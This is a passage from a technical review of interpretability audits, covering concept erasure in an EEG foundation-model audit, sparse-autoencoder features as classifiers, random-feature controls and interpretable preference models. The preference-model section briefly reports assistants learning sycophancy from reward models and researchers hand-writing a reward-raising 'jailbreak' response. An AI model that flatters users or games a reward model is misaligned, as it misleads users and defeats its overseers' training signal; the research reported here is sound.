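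Belrose and colleagues also compared LEACE with SAL, a method without whitening, by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. SAL raised the models' prediction loss by 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as LEACE did, while erasing random directions had little effect. They concluded that they would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech if they had used only SAL. The EEG audit uses essentially the same projection as SAL, so its drops may also be too large, although it erases at only one layer.

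The choice of layer can cause errors in the opposite direction. The auditors erased each feature at the layer where it was easiest to read, which isn't necessarily the layer where it matters most. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, performance fell most at layer 11, whereas linear probes read them best at earlier layers. Later layers may also rebuild a feature from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

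### The verdict and the results

The auditors declare a feature used when it meets four conditions:

1. It passed the encoding screen on the validation set.
2. The 95% bootstrap interval for its drop on the test set lies entirely above zero.
3. The drop on the test set is still significant after a correction for testing 63 features.
4. The drop is larger than the drop from erasing a random subspace.

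They also built erasers from shuffled and from Gaussian feature values, and trained a new probe on the erased representation to check that the feature was gone. They recorded these results alongside the verdict, but a feature could fail any of these checks and still count as used.

The second condition is weaker than it looks because the auditors resampled individual rows instead of people, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. The fourth condition is met whenever the drop is larger than the random drop, even if the difference could easily be due to chance.

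The third condition uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05k/63, and accepts the first k features. With 128 bootstrap resamples, the smallest p-value the auditors' formula can give is 1/129, or about 0.0078. The limit is 0.0071 for k = 9 and 0.0079 for k = 10, so no feature can pass unless at least ten do. Whether one feature counts as used therefore depends partly on how many others show a drop, a problem that more resamples would fix.

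The 648 combinations that met all four conditions are spread unevenly over the pairings. For each pairing, the table gives the number of used features out of 63.

| Task | CSBrain | CBraMod | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 37 | 53 | 47 |
| Stress | 6 | 47 | 29 |
| Sleep staging | 47 | 57 | 54 |
| Seizure type | 45 | 47 | 42 |
| Seizure detection | 42 | 32 | 63 |

Fifty of the 63 features were each used by all three models on at least two tasks. Adding up the published counts by family gives rates from 57% for relations between electrodes (119 of 210 combinations) to 80% for coupling between rhythms (60 of 75). Spectral features had the largest total effect and a rate of 79% (189 of 240).

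Some of these results are hard to believe as claims about individual features. LaBraM supposedly uses the entire catalogue to detect seizures. When it classifies seizure types, erasing any one of six features lowers macro-F1 by the same 0.529, from 0.700 to 0.171. The six include the relative power of gamma, at 30 to 45 Hz, and a wavelet measure that mainly reflects activity at about 3 to 6 Hz. A model that gave every recording the same answer would score 0.167 on this task, which has three equally common classes. Each erasure probably left LaBraM giving nearly every recording the same answer, so the results show that the edits damaged the network but are weak evidence about which features it relied on.

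### When erasing one feature removes another

Suppose a representation holds only one cue, B, which varies along a single direction u, so that h = Bu. The task is to separate recordings with positive B from those with negative B, and the full model does this with an AUC of 1. The catalogue doesn't include B, but it does include a feature A that has a correlation of 0.2 with B and that the network never computes. A and B each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error.

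The best linear prediction of A from the representation is 0.2B, with an R² of 0.2² = 0.04, so A just passes the encoding screen. The covariance of h with A is 0.2u, so the eraser projects out u. This leaves nothing of the representation, and the AUC falls from 1 to 0.5. Under the audit's rules, A would count as used.

A shares only 4% of its variance with B, but erasing A removed all of B. The strength of the correlation affects the singular value, which is used only to decide whether to erase the direction u. If the eraser removes u, it does so completely, so a correlation of 0.9 would have produced the same drop.

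The random-subspace control doesn't reveal the mistake. In a space with 200 dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/200 of its squared length along u. Erasing that direction shrinks B slightly but doesn't change the ranking of the recordings, so the AUC stays at 1. The control correctly shows that u matters more than an arbitrary direction, but not whether u stands for A or B. Training a new probe on the erased representation doesn't help either, because A can no longer be read from it.

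Comparing against the shuffled eraser would expose the problem in this simple case. Shuffled values of A still correlate slightly with B by chance, and u is the only direction that varies, so the shuffled eraser also removes u and causes the same drop. But if the other 199 directions carried unrelated signals of equal strength, the chance correlations would spread over all 200 directions, and the shuffled eraser would leave u mostly intact. Real representations usually lie between these extremes, so requiring the real eraser to cause a larger drop than the shuffled one would remove some false verdicts but not all.

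LEACE would also fail here because the representation has no other direction to preserve. A variant called Oracle LEACE would do better. It uses the feature's actual value for each input and subtracts only what that value predicts, giving h − 0.2Au and leaving 96% of the variance. The auditors could have used it, since they had computed every feature for every recording. But it helps only when the correlation is weak. With a correlation of 0.9, it would remove 81% of the variance.

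The cue B could even be the diagnosis the network is forming. If a layer already separates depressed from healthy people, any feature that differs between the two groups will covary with the direction that separates them. Erasing the feature then removes part of the diagnosis, even if the network reached it without using that feature. One response is to compute the covariance within each diagnosis instead of across everyone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws this distinction between erasing a property globally and within each stratum of the task. However, erasing within strata could miss the network's real use of a feature that matters mainly because it differs between the diagnoses.

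### What correlated catalogues do to the verdicts

The EEG catalogue has many correlated features. It contains the variance of the voltage, its standard deviation and its root mean square, and the last two are identical when the mean voltage is zero. Several other features are ratios of band powers that are also in the catalogue. Within each family, the auditors grouped features with a correlation of at least 0.8 and counted only the strongest in each group when adding up the family's effect. This did not change the verdicts on individual features or address correlations between families or below 0.8. A verdict of "used" therefore means only that the network relies on something that covaries with the feature.

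Experiments on text classifiers show that this error occurs in practice. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained classifiers only on examples with the same value of a particular concept, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never" or "nobody". They then erased the concept using data in which it correlated with the task. Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation they tested, although erasure did much less harm when there was no correlation. The drop in accuracy was therefore not evidence that the classifier had used the concept.

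Kumar and colleagues erased concepts with INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the direction the classifier relies on. INLP can eventually remove far more than the audit's single projection does, so we can't infer from their results how often the EEG verdicts are wrong. To find out, the auditors could run the same kind of test. They would train an output layer on recordings chosen so that a feature can't help with the task, check that the output doesn't depend on that feature, and then count how often the erasure procedure still marks it as used.

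Elazar and colleagues used another check that the EEG audit lacks. After erasing a property, they gave the model that property's true value and retrained the later layers. If performance recovered, losing the property could explain the damage. In the worked case, supplying A would raise the AUC only from 0.5 to about 0.59 if both variables are normally distributed. The remaining gap would show that the eraser had removed something besides A.

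Canby and colleagues measured such collateral damage directly. They trained separate probes to check whether an edit removed the intended property (completeness) and left other properties alone (selectivity). The two properties were independent in the training data, so a probe for one couldn't rely on the other. In BERT's final layer, two methods for removing a property had completeness of about 0.3 and selectivity of about 0.78, on scales from 0 to 1. A method that changed the property to a different value, such as from singular to plural, scored 1.00 and 0.72. The removal methods' completeness may be low partly because removing a property altogether produces an unnatural result, since no ordinary English noun lacks grammatical number.

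An EEG version of this experiment could shift the representation towards higher alpha power and test whether the diagnosis changes as expected. The same correlations could still confound the edit, and selectivity probes can detect damage only to properties that somebody has named, so they would miss damage to B if it is unnamed.

Another approach is to protect task information during erasure. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduced SPLICE, which adds to LEACE the requirement that the covariance between the representation and the task label stay the same. This limits the unintended loss of task information, but in an audit it could also protect the information whose use the researcher wants to test. In the worked case, SPLICE has no solution because it would have to remove u to hide A and keep u to preserve the label.

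When B is in the catalogue, a simpler remedy is to subtract from A whatever the other features predict and screen only the remainder. In this example, the remainder A − 0.2B has no covariance with B, so it fails the encoding screen. This doesn't work if the relevant cue is missing from the catalogue. Erasing many features together instead tests the catalogue as a whole.

False verdicts also affect the surrogate. If the surrogate received only A, it would have an AUC of about 0.59 and a closure ratio of about 0.18, even though the network relies on one simple cue.

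### Selecting and scoring on the same test data

The second and third conditions for use and the comparison with a random subspace all rely on the test set. The auditors then gave the surrogate the features that passed and scored it on the same test set. This contradicts the protocol in their appendix, according to which "no test-side statistic feeds back into selection".

Using the test set to confirm that erasing a feature lowers performance is sound if the only claim is that the network uses the feature. It becomes a problem when the same recordings are also used to score the surrogate. Suppose that, by chance, theta power separates the classes unusually well in these recordings. Erasing it would hurt the full model more than usual, so theta power would be more likely to be selected, and the same coincidence would raise the surrogate's score.

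The bias is probably small, for two reasons. The auditors selected features by their effect on the full model rather than by how much they improved the surrogate, so the chance effects only partly overlap. The selection was also mild, keeping 43 of 63 features on average, whereas choosing the best five from thousands would make the result much more susceptible to chance.

The published scores allow a rough check, because the auditors also fitted a surrogate to all 63 features. The surrogate fitted to the selected features scored lower than this one in nine pairings, the same in two and higher in four. Its largest advantage was 0.021, and it scored 0.008 lower on average. Some of the smaller differences may be numerical noise, since the two scores differ by 0.003 even for LaBraM's seizure detection, where all 63 features were selected. Using the whole catalogue with the published floors would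 raise the average closure ratio from 79.3% to 81.4%.

So the leak doesn't explain why hand-crafted features do well in this audit. But it may still have had an effect, because the selected surrogate might have scored even lower if the auditors had chosen its features on other data. The risk is greatest on the two smallest test sets, seizure type and stress. The stress test set has 192 rows. Even if they are independent and the classes are balanced, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance could easily affect the result. The full models beat the floor by only about 0.3 on the stress task, so a bias of 0.01 in AUC would change the closure ratio by about 0.03.

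A fourth split would remove the leak. The auditors would fit the probes, erasers and surrogate on the training set, and choose λ and the peak layer on the validation set. They would use a new selection set to decide which features count as used, and keep the test set for the surrogate's final score. Each person's recordings would have to stay within one split. Alternatively, the auditors could select the features on the validation set, for which they had already saved the erasure results. That would require no new recordings, but they would then be choosing the peak layers and the features from the same data.

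The seizure-type dataset has only 300 rows, so a fourth split would leave very few in each. The auditors could instead divide the people in the test set into two halves, select features on one half and score the surrogate on the other, then swap the halves and average the scores. Also scoring each surrogate on the half used to select its features would give a direct estimate of the bias.

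## Using features found by machine

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features from the network's own representations, so it can sometimes find cues that a hand-made catalogue omits because nobody has thought of them. Researchers then pick the few learned features that best predict the label. Unlike catalogue features, these have no names at first, so researchers work out what each one responds to before fitting a simple classifier on them.

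Most of this research concerns language models, which split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a representation at each token.

### From a representation to named features

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a representation x into a list of feature values z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

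The function σ sets most of the values to zero. A common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the representation space, so the decoder rebuilds x by adding up a few directions in the amounts given by z. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

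The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer designs instead limit how many features can be active. The list of features is usually much longer than the representation. Korznikov and colleagues learned 73,728 features from representations of 2,304 numbers, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time.

The superposition hypothesis is the reason to expect these features to be meaningful. It holds that a network stores more concepts than its representation has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at once. If so, an autoencoder might recover those directions. But it is trained only to reconstruct the representation accurately with few active features, which doesn't guarantee that it will find them.

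Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders recover the true directions, using artificial data for which these were known. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active in each vector and some directions active much less often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders recovered mostly the common directions. A rare cue that matters for a diagnosis could therefore be missing from a learned set of features, just as it could be missing from a catalogue.

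To choose features for a classifier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compare each feature's average value in the two classes:

$$d_i = \lvert m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}\rvert$$

Here mᵢ⁺ and mᵢ⁻ are the averages of feature i over the training examples with and without the property of interest. Kantamneni and colleagues keep the k features with the largest differences and fit a logistic regression on them, using 16 features for a readable classifier and 128 for a better score. Because the ranking treats each feature separately, it can miss two features that are informative only together, and it can select several near-duplicates. The ranking also differs from the EEG audit's screening because it can select features that predict the label but that the network doesn't use.

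A text of 100 tokens produces 100 lists of feature values, which researchers have to combine into one. Suppose a hotel review reads "The room was dirty but the staff were kind", and one learned feature responds to dirt. The feature may be active at "dirty" and zero at "kind", so using only the last token's values would lose it. Taking each feature's maximum over the text would keep it, as would adding up the values, but sums tend to grow with the length of the text. Some researchers then convert each total to 1 or 0, depending on whether it passes a threshold.

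Naming thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model read the description and predicted which of 100 other texts would activate the feature. Half of those texts activated it, so guessing would score 50%.

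The automatic descriptions of these features can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian items with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Comparisons with the raw representation

Researchers usually treat the performance of a classifier trained on the raw representation as the ceiling for learned features. That classifier has access to at least as much information, but its inputs have no human-readable labels.

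*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes preliminary experiments at the AI company Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. Classifiers that used each learned feature's maximum over the prompt did about as well as those using the raw representation, or slightly better, on synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on a test set labelled "human". On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, the learned features reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw representation.

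The features also helped Bricken and colleagues find a flaw in the training data. One feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits, and the classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. When the researchers added instructions like these to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers, including the one without named features, rated almost all of them harmless.

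They also trained a classifier on only the part of the representation that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, and it performed about as well as one trained on the learned features. They tentatively suggest that the penalty on large values makes the autoencoder understate each feature, leaving traces of it in the part that isn't rebuilt. Whatever the cause, the result matters for interpreting closure, because learned features can recover most of a score even when the discarded part of the representation is about as predictive.

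Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their baselines were five methods trained on the raw representation: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task they chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, first choosing among only the baselines, then including the learned features as well. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the learned features had the best validation AUC on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

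The researchers expected learned features to help more when the data were poor. They tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples and classes that made up between 5% and 95% of the data, and found no benefit on average at any setting. Learned features did no better when the researchers randomly mislabelled up to half the training examples. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, logistic regression on the raw representation often generalised better. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English texts but only 0.64 in French ones.

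Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether learned features improve on the best available classifier. An audit can use a weaker standard, because a transparent surrogate can be useful even if it scores slightly lower. The paper's results are evidence against the claim that learned features make better classifiers, but a small average drop in performance is compatible with a high closure ratio.

The researchers also questioned whether named features are necessary for finding flaws in a dataset. One learned feature separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, mainly by responding to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely than the human ones to end with a full stop. The researchers then ran the ordinary classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and also found punctuation where it responded most strongly.

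Gallifant, Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025). They studied three Gemma 2 models on tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They added up each feature's values across the text, converted each total to 0 or 1, and fitted a logistic regression on all the features. These classifiers had a macro-F1 above 0.8. In the multilingual toxicity experiments, they scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the raw representation and 0.75 to 0.80 for a small selection of learned features.

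A classifier that uses all of an autoencoder's features isn't a transparent surrogate. The autoencoders had between about 16,000 and 131,000 features, and nobody could read that many weights. The selections of 10 to 50 features are closer to what an audit needs. Across all the layers and language pairs, the full set produced the highest individual scores, but the small selections had a better average and varied less.

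In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) reduced the number of features much further. Their method compresses a document's embedding, a single vector representing the whole text, into 16 yes-or-no features, of which about six are active. It learns the features without labels, by trying to rebuild the embedding. On 127,600 news items in four topics, a logistic regression on the 16 features had a balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) of 85.62%, compared with 91.09% for the full embedding. Iacus and Qi report this as 94% of the embedding's performance. Guessing would score 25%, so the closure ratio is 60.62/66.09, or about 0.92.

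Those 16 features capture only 16% of the variance in the embeddings, so most of that variance is unnecessary for telling the four topics apart. Compression may lose more of the information needed to predict other properties. On tweets about airlines, balanced accuracy with 16 features was 97.60% for identifying the airline but only 54.39% for sentiment, compared with about 17% and 33% for guessing. The weak sentiment result could be due to the original embedding, the compression, or both.

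The meaning of a single yes-or-no feature can also depend on the other features. Iacus and Qi compared two groups of mostly sports articles that differed in only one of the 16 features. "Touchdown" or "quarterback" appeared in 45.75% of the articles in one group and 1.62% in the other. American football is therefore a reasonable name for the feature in those articles, but the comparison doesn't establish what the feature means in articles about business.

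| Study | Inputs to the feature classifier | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Maximum of each feature over the prompt | Raw representation, last token or maximum | Similar or slightly better on synthetic prompts, slightly worse on "human" ones |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 features at the last token | Best of five methods on the raw representation | No average improvement over 113 tasks |
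| Gallifant and colleagues | All features, summed and converted to 0 or 1 | Raw representation at the last token | Macro-F1 of 0.85–0.90 against 0.80–0.85 on toxicity |
| Iacus and Qi | 16 yes-or-no features per document | Full embedding | Balanced accuracy of 85.6% against 91.1% on news topics |

Differences in pooling and in the strength of the baselines could explain much of the disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues used every token for the learned features but only the last token for the raw representation. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token for both, learned features won on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's maximum over the text, while still using only the last token for the raw representation, raised this to 19.6% on a subset of 60 tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% when they also combined tokens for the raw representation, using a weighted average with weights learned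 from the data.

The number of tasks matters too, because Bricken and colleagues studied only one problem, which could be among the few where learned features do well. The amount of training data seems less important. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit at any training size, while Gallifant and colleagues still saw an advantage when they trained on only a tenth of their data. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how each group selected features and from the toxicity task itself.

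### Random directions as a control

Learned features are computed from a representation in which the network has already done much of the processing a simple classifier needs to predict the answer. The classifier can therefore perform well on these features even if they are meaningless. Hand-crafted features mostly avoid this problem.

Suppose the representation has n numbers, and the best linear classifier on it computes the score wᵀx. Draw n random directions, make them the rows of a matrix R, and use the products Rx as features. R is invertible with probability 1, so

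$$w^\top x = \big(R^{-\top}w\big)^\top (Rx)$$

A linear classifier on the random features can therefore reproduce every score exactly. Its closure ratio would be 1, although no one could say what any of the features meant.

Using only a few features makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because researchers choose those few from a very large pool. If representations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a correlation of only about 0.09 with the ideal score wᵀx. If they varied in only 50 dimensions, the best would reach about 0.55. Variation in real representations is often concentrated in this way. In the news embeddings that Iacus and Qi used, 16 of the 1,024 directions contain 24.5% of the variance, compared with 1.6% if it were spread evenly.

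The appropriate control is to repeat the entire procedure with an equal number of random features that are active about as often as the learned ones. The researcher should select the same number of them, using the same training data, pooling and classifier. Otherwise the learned features could perform better merely because the researcher had more of them to choose from.

Korznikov and colleagues ran controls of this kind on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained only its thresholds and the decoder. In another, they fixed the decoder and trained the encoder. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move slightly from their random starting points, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those points. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers using the best one or five features from one autoencoder design, averaged over tasks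 such as identifying a text's language, topic or sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Features | Layer 12, one | Layer 12, five | Layer 19, one | Layer 19, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |
| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |

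The random encoder is the most relevant control for a surrogate, because the classifier's inputs come from the encoder. With a random decoder, the encoder still learns, so the feature values aren't random. Even the random encoder recovers 62% to 78% of the trained features' advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance.

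They conclude that the random versions match trained autoencoders on standard tests, but their figures show that training helps. When the classifier used a single feature, the trained features were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons across models, layers and types of control. Random features are therefore a strong baseline but not a substitute for trained ones. Suppose a classifier on the raw representation scored 0.92 at layer 12. Five trained features would then have a closure ratio of 0.349/0.42 = 0.83 measured from guessing, but 0.118/0.189 = 0.62 measured from the random encoder.

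Some of the smaller gaps are also hard to distinguish from noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated standard tests five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The difference between two single runs had to be about 0.035 to be reliable when one feature was selected, and 0.012 when five were. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, so these thresholds don't apply exactly to their results, but the gap of 0.029 between the trained features and the random decoder at layer 12 is too small to mean much. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five was far more precise, with thresholds of 0.004 and 0.008.

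A set of learned features can also pass these tests without matching the network's real features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial representations with known directions. For nearly every autoencoder, classifiers using 16 learned features detected individual true features with accuracy above 0.99, but the average similarity between the learned and true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier score near its maximum therefore doesn't show whether a set of features is good or mediocre.

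### Whether people can understand the features

Convincing names don't solve this problem, because random features can have them too. In Korznikov and colleagues' automatic naming test, trained features scored 0.90 on average, and features from the nearly random decoder scored 0.88. With the random encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. One example from the random versions is a feature for "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". One likely reason is that similar texts have similar representations, so the texts that lie furthest along even a random direction tend to have something in common.

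The names can also change from one training run to the next. Chanin cites research by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Two researchers could follow the same procedure and get surrogates with similar scores but different explanations.

For images, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested understanding directly with 377 people. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision models, two that had learned from labelled images and four foundation models. They then chose the features that contributed most to a simple classifier's predictions on 559 images.

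Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used other neural networks to measure how well each description fitted the images and how similar different people's descriptions were.

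| Model | Location score (chance = 50) | Fit of description (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

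People did better than chance on every model, so the features mean something to them. But all four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, a model of similar size trained on labels. People were most confident with DINOv2, even though it had the lowest scores for location and agreement. Researchers should therefore not assume that a feature's name is right because the feature was easy to name.

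Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how understandable a model's features were and how well it performed on three vision tasks. The study included only six models, so this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. For instance, the correlation between image classification accuracy and the fit of descriptions was −0.60, which could reflect a real trade-off that the study was too small to confirm. They did find that features active in small, well-defined areas were easier to understand, with a correlation of 0.91 between this property and the location score.

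Colin and colleagues also show why tests of understanding need a measured baseline. In an earlier type of test, people saw some images that activated a feature strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating examples with ones that revealed little about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, probably by ruling out the wrong answer. The model that had seemed less understandable scored higher when results were measured from these baselines instead of from 50%.

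An auditor could test whether the names of a surrogate's features capture what the features measure. Someone who knows only the names would read each new input and estimate the feature values, and the surrogate would run on those estimates instead of the actual values. A sharp drop in its score would mean that it had relied on information the names don't convey.

### Preference models

Research on AI assistants includes a close equivalent of that test. Developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer, fit a preference model (also called a reward model) to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to produce responses that the model scores highly. If the model rewards flattery, the assistant may learn to flatter, so developers need to know which properties the preference model favours.

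Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences. They asked GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 named features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. Each comparison gave a value of 1, 0 or −1, and a logistic regression used these values to predict which response people preferred. Its inputs were therefore GPT-4's judgments of the named features rather than activations from inside a preference model.

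The regression was Bayesian, so it produced a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single estimate. The assumption before fitting the data was that the weights were probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative.

The regression predicted 71.3% of human choices correctly on new pairs. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data was about 72% accurate. If guessing is right half the time, the closure ratio is 21.3/22, or about 0.97.

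Whether a response matched the user's beliefs and biases was among the strongest predictors of whether it was preferred, although its exact rank depended on the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, so the regression's accuracy came from combining many small effects.

This closure ratio compares how well the regression and the preference model predict human choices, not how often they agree with each other. With accuracies of 71.3% and 72%, they could agree on as few as 43% of pairs or as many as 99%. To learn what the preference model rewards, Sharma and colleagues would need to fit the same regression to its choices. The regression's 23 weights are easy to read, but its inputs are less transparent because GPT-4 supplied them. GPT-4 may call a response "truthful" partly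 because it considers the response better overall. The feature would then carry more information than its name suggests, as with leakage in concept bottleneck models.

Sharma and colleagues also had to choose their 23 features in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to find features without such a list. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, they compute an embedding of each response, learn sparse features from the embeddings, and select the ones that predict which response people prefer, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". Across six datasets, five to ten of these features accounted for much of the preference signal. The 2026 paper covers seven datasets and finds that a small number of understandable features account for most of the signal.

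The features differed considerably between datasets. According to Movva and colleagues, Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, whereas raters for two other datasets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where people compare AI responses, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A fixed list of "good" qualities could easily miss such differences.

These features come from text embeddings, so they don't directly reflect what a preference model has learned from human choices. A random-direction control would still be useful, because the features reflect whatever the embedding model learned about language.

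That control matters more when the features come from the preference model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on learned features and uses GPT-4o to name them. Among the features that correlate positively with human preferences, one responds to mathematical and programming content and another to privacy, respect and responsible communication.

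*SparseRM* (2025) also predicts preferences from a small number of learned features. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, only four of the top ten features had descriptions that the paper directly links to judging whether a statement is correct. For one of the four, "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling", the link is fairly loose. The classifier may predict preferences well, but the feature descriptions explain only part of how it does so.

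Intervening on the data or the responses gives stronger evidence than prediction alone. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers looked for the learned features that most raised or lowered the reward from a 7-billion-parameter preference model, then used them to write a "jailbreak" response by hand. Movva and colleagues used their features to find harmful examples in the LMArena data and corrected the preference labels. Training on the corrected data improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

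## Fitting the surrogate and computing the closure ratio

Once a researcher has chosen a target and a set of features, the first step in fitting the surrogate is to turn every input into a row of numbers.

One feature can fill several columns. In *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, 49 of the 63 features have a value at each electrode, which the auditors reduce to six summary statistics. Ten more have a value for each pair of electrodes, which they reduce to five. The other four are single numbers. These rules give 49 × 6 + 10 × 5 + 4 = 348 columns, but the auditors report 328.

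The columns are in different units. Relative band power lies between 0 and 1, for example, while the variance of a voltage trace can be in the hundreds. The fit penalises large weights, which would put features with small values at a disadvantage because they need large weights to have any effect. Standardising prevents this by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both must be calculated from the training rows and reused for the test rows. Otherwise a recording's feature values would depend on which other recordings were in the test set.

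The auditors then fit a logistic regression by choosing the weights W, along with a constant for each class, that minimise

$$\sum_i \omega_{y_i}\big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here xᵢ is a training row, yᵢ is its true class, and p is the probability the classifier gives to that class. The class weight ω is inversely proportional to the number of training rows in the class. With 90 healthy rows and 10 depressed ones, each depressed row counts nine times as much as a healthy one, so the two classes have equal influence.

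Class weights matter most for macro-F1, because an unweighted classifier may rarely predict a rare class. They affect AUC less, since with two classes they mainly shift all the log-odds by a similar amount and leave the ranking almost unchanged. They also inflate the predicted probabilities of rare classes, so these probabilities should not be read as actual risks.

The auditors set λ to 0.0001 for every task, from sleep staging with 71,180 training rows to seizure type with 109, where overfitting is a much greater danger. Choosing λ on the validation set would have adapted it to each task.

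For the floor, they replace the features with the same number of columns of random Gaussian numbers and refit the classifier with the same settings.

### What the choice of classifier commits one to

A logistic regression adds up weighted columns, so raising a column by one unit always changes the log-odds by the same amount, regardless of its starting value or the values in the other columns. The model therefore can't capture the effect of a feature whose low and high values both suggest illness, or of one that matters only when another feature is high.

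An additive model replaces each column's fixed weight with a curve. It can handle the feature whose high and low values are both unhealthy, and a reader can inspect each curve on a graph. But it adds up each feature's contribution separately, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of features.

Decision trees can capture combinations of features, because the answer to one question determines which question comes next. But they approximate gradual trends with steps, and a small change in the training data can alter an early question and everything below it. A rule list is a chain of "if" statements in which the first matching rule gives the answer. Short lists are easy to follow, but each rule applies only to the cases that earlier rules missed, so a reader can't interpret a rule on its own.

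Any claim about the features therefore depends on the classifier used. The EEG audit's results apply to weighted sums of the columns, and a tree or an additive model might recover more from the same features. Researchers should choose the classifier in advance or on the validation set, because trying four kinds and reporting the best test score would inflate the ratio.

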